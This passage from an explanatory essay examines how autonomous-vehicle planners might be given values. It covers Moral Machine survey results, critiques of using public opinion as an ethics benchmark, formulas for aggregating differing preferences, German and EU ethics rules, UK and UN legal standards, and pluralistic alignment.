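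The dilemmas varied nine factors: the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Because the website mixed these factors at random, the researchers could work out how much each one mattered, averaged over the others. When the choice was between young and old, visitors spared the younger group about three times in four, a difference of 49 percentage points between the two groups. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Visitors only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and keeping the car on course.

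Nearly 493,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion slightly changed the strength of these preferences but never reversed one. Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in the Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, where people also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

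Some of the differences were correlated with economic conditions. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters over low-status ones more strongly. A manufacturer that tuned its cars to each country's answers would therefore favour high-status people most in the countries with the most inequality.

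The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what a society wants. The dilemmas also left out uncertainty by making every character's age and fate known, whereas the pedestrian detectors described earlier missed 44% of children. Visitors had to pick one of two outcomes, so anyone who thought a car should ignore age couldn't say so and could only click at random or decide on some other basis.

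### Approving of a car and riding in it

People's answers also depend on whether they are judging a car or choosing one for themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans from 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved.

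Participants in another survey imagined riding with a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but they did not want to own a car that would make it. Their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers at all costs.

This is a problem for methods that learn values from behaviour. Survey answers and purchases are both behaviour, so under Russell's third principle both are evidence of preferences, yet they support opposite reward functions. People may be answering the moral question as members of the public, who are sometimes on foot, and the purchase question as passengers. Even if that explains the conflict, the designer still has to decide which answer should govern the car.

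A government could require every car to minimise casualties, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore increase deaths overall, if it delays cars that would prevent far more crashes than these dilemmas involve. They also note that attitudes may change because the issue is so new. Willingness to buy matters less for driverless taxis, since passengers don't buy the car and may never learn how it ranks collisions.

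### Surveys as an ethical benchmark

Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, objects to the reasoning behind scoring planners by how often they agree with the public's 40 million decisions. Harris reconstructs that reasoning in four steps and argues that the experiment fails at every one. In this reconstruction, the researchers would find out what the public prefers, advertise those preferences as the best solutions, treat public agreement as moral permission, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others.

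Awad and colleagues do not go that far in the original article, where they grant that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". But the criticism has some basis, because several members of the team also used the data to propose a voting-based system for ethical decisions, as LaCroix and Luccioni point out in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025).

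LaCroix and Luccioni think no benchmark could measure whether a machine is ethical. The survey describes what people say they want a car to do, but it doesn't follow that the car ought to do it. Philosophers also design moral dilemmas to expose tensions between theories, so the dilemmas have no agreed right answers to score a machine against. A benchmark of ethics would also need moral facts to exist and researchers to know them, and philosophers dispute both. *Machine Ethics* similarly argues that parents would be outraged if ethics lessons taught children to imitate the majority.

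These arguments count against the label more than against the measurement. A check can still measure whether a planner's choices match the values of a named group of people, and LaCroix and Luccioni themselves recommend talking about values because that makes researchers say whose values they mean. Brown and colleagues' driver's test meets this standard, since it is meant only to establish agreement with a particular examiner.

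A different objection applies even if the public's verdict on every dilemma is correct. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers deciding how much of a car's training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. More crash data might improve the car's choices in a crash but make its ordinary driving worse, so that it crashes more often. With invented numbers, a car trained only on ordinary driving might have 10 unavoidable crashes and kill five people each time, when it could have killed one. A car trained on dilemmas might kill only one person each time but have 60 such crashes. The first car would kill 50 people and the second 60, so somebody who wants to save the most lives should choose the first, even though it gets every dilemma wrong.

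This argument applies directly to a driving policy learned from examples. It is weaker for a planner with an explicit rulebook, which can rank one collision above another without driving any differently the rest of the time. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds that cars make a long series of decisions under uncertainty, so the choice of what their reward functions should favour matters far more than any single dilemma.

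The Moral Machine's creators now defend a smaller role for it. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, in Behavioral Scientist, compares it to opinion polls and public comment periods, which inform policymakers without binding them. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reports that the public disagrees with experts and that citizens of different countries disagree with each other, which is useful to know before choosing a standard. For example, the survey suggests that a regulator who decides cars must give children no special priority will have to explain that decision when a car kills a child. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes "hybrid" methods, which combine lay people's intuitions with expert judgement.

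### Combining values that differ

Anyone who builds one planner for many people has to turn their different answers into a single number. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, choose the consensus x that minimises

(s₁|x₁ − x|ᵖ + s₂|x₂ − x|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

where xᵢ is the answer of group i and sᵢ is that group's influence, such as its population. The number p is at least 1, and the higher it is, the more a large disagreement counts compared with several small ones. If three groups of equal influence give a value weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the results are as follows:

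| What the formula minimises | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement (p = 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Squared disagreement (p = 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Largest disagreement (p = ∞) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Minimising total disagreement gives the median, which favours the majority. The third group could have answered 0.3 or 1 without changing it. Minimising squared disagreement gives the mean, so every group moves the result in proportion to its influence. Minimising the largest disagreement gives the midpoint between the two extremes. This favours whoever is furthest from the rest, and a group of a dozen people counts as much as a group of a million. It also rewards exaggeration the most. If the third group claims 1 instead of 0.8, the median does not change, the mean rises to 0.47 and the midpoint rises to 0.6.

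The choice of formula can change the car's route. Suppose the three groups think a close pass is as bad as 2, 2 and 8 minutes of delay. Route A takes 10 minutes and has one close pass, while route B takes 14 minutes and has none. With the median, A totals 12 minutes and the car takes it. With the mean, the routes tie at 14. With the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, A totals 15 and the car takes B. If the third group are the cyclists, the median is set by the two groups who face none of the danger.

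Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrated the method with survey data from 34 European countries. They scored each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness, with 0.5 meaning indifference. Minimising total disagreement gave a consensus of 0.504 when countries had equal weight and 0.444 when they were weighted by population, so the choice of weights switched the consensus from religiosity to permissiveness. Minimising the largest disagreement gave 0.58 with either weighting, which is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22). The other 32 countries had no effect on that result.

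Rankings are harder to combine than single numbers. Suppose three groups each rank three driving rules:

- The first group puts clearance above lane keeping, and lane keeping above traffic flow.
- The second puts lane keeping above traffic flow, and traffic flow above clearance.
- The third puts traffic flow above clearance, and clearance above lane keeping.

Two groups out of three put clearance above lane keeping, two put lane keeping above traffic flow, and two put traffic flow above clearance. The majority's priorities form a circle, so they cannot serve as a rulebook. Lera-Leri and colleagues combine preferences one pair of values at a time, so their method can reproduce the circle. This can't happen in their example, which had only two values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) counts such cases among the well-known limits on merging many people's values into one ordering,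 which come from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

### Ethics codes for automated driving

A code can exclude some preferences, however many people hold them. In 2017, a commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of their three strongest preferences. It allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries, but prohibits trading one victim off against another. It also prohibits people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who had no part in it.

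Germany made part of this binding in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives against each other based on personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban and also prohibit ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. This rules out the passenger-first car that Bonnefon's participants most wanted to buy.

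An examiner could look for such distinctions by changing only the pedestrian, as Yoldas and colleagues did, but would still have to interpret the result. Under Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula, a collision that would change a 75-kilogram adult's speed by 9.5 metres per second would change a 25-kilogram child's by 9.8. A planner that estimated mass would therefore leave children slightly more room. The wording does not make clear whether that is a forbidden distinction by age or an accurate estimate of harm.

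The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020, chaired by Bonnefon, took a statistical approach. Its twenty recommendations are not legally binding. The group doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in each unavoidable crash, so it proposed judging how cars distribute risk over all their driving and whether they reduce the inequality between well-protected and vulnerable road users. A manufacturer following this advice would need evidence from more than a single plan to show how much harm its cars do to pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants, relative to how much each group uses the road.

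### Legal standards

A designer can copy traffic law into the planner where the law is specific. In Germany, for example, drivers overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. But most of driving depends on vaguer duties, and for these lawmakers have resorted to comparing the car with a good human driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which regulators will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The first aim is more demanding, because the average driver's record includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If average drivers had 10 crashes over a given distance and careful, competent ones had 4, a car with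 7 would make the roads safer but fall short of the first aim. In June 2025 the government opened a call for evidence on what the principles should contain. It aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

Under the Act, a company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Showing that a planner is careful and competent will probably take several kinds of evidence, because relying on crash rates alone would require enormous mileage, and a planner can be careless for a long time without hitting anybody. If nothing else had happened, a crash count would have missed Cruise's taxi speeding up while a woman crossed its lane.

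The United Nations has turned a similar standard into arithmetic. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane, at first only in slow motorway traffic. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If a slower vehicle cuts in at a steady speed, after its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

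v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 12, the limit is 1.35 seconds. The formula assumes that the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. Had the regulators allowed a delay of 0.75 seconds, the limit would be 1.75, and the car would have an excuse for more of its collisions. So the number contains a judgement about how much other people may expect of the car, much like the braking parameters in Mobileye's safety model.

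In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it on for a vote planned for that June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities would audit how the company manages safety and test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and the company would have to report problems once the vehicle was in use. This approach suits a planner whose behaviour nobody can capture in a formula, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

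Law has an advantage over surveys and expert codes because legislatures and regulators can be held to account for it and courts can enforce it. But it tends to set only a minimum standard. In a German town, a planner can legally leave every cyclist exactly 1.5 metres, even if leaving another 20 centimetres would not inconvenience its passenger.

### Preferences or principles people can accept

Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* relies on people's preferences. The machine learns what each person wants instead of adopting one set of values, so people don't all have to agree on a morality. But some preferences are unjust, like a preference for saving high-status pedestrians. *Human Compatible* also considers whether a machine should disregard a person's wish to see others suffer. Any rule for discarding preferences needs some justification other than the preferences themselves.

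The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept on reflection. These might come from widely supported ideas such as human rights, from what people would choose without knowing their own position in society, or from a fair voting procedure. A planner's designer would then owe a reason to everyone the planner affects. A cyclist has little cause to accept a planner's decision because most survey respondents valued cyclists' safety at two minutes of a driver's time, even if the survey is accurate. A rule that every driver must leave cyclists a set amount of room would be easier to defend to them.

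Critics of a fixed standard add that values change. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of growing concern for the environment, which may require a system to rank sustainability higher than before. They also warn that a system can infer the wrong values from behaviour. An employee who cares about honesty may withhold information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks for it, and a system that learned only from that negotiation would infer that honesty mattered little to the employee. Two people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same value, as when one defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community and another opposes it because it harms the community.

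McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, not a property that a machine acquires once. On that definition, a planner that passes a check would need to be tested again later, because the right answers may change while the planner stays the same. But updating a planner with every change in opinion is also risky because, as McKinlay and colleagues note, machines may shape the values they are supposed to follow. If self-driving cars routinely passed cyclists closely, people might come to regard it as normal, and a planner that updated itself from their answers would mistake the effect of its own driving for evidence that close passing is acceptable.

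Another response to disagreement is to use different values for different people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises methods that fit a system to average preferences because they hide legitimate differences between groups. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes recent work that lets different people set different targets. This works well for how gently a car brakes or whether it takes the scenic route, but not for how much room it leaves a cyclist, who shares the road with thousands of passengers and has no say in their settings.
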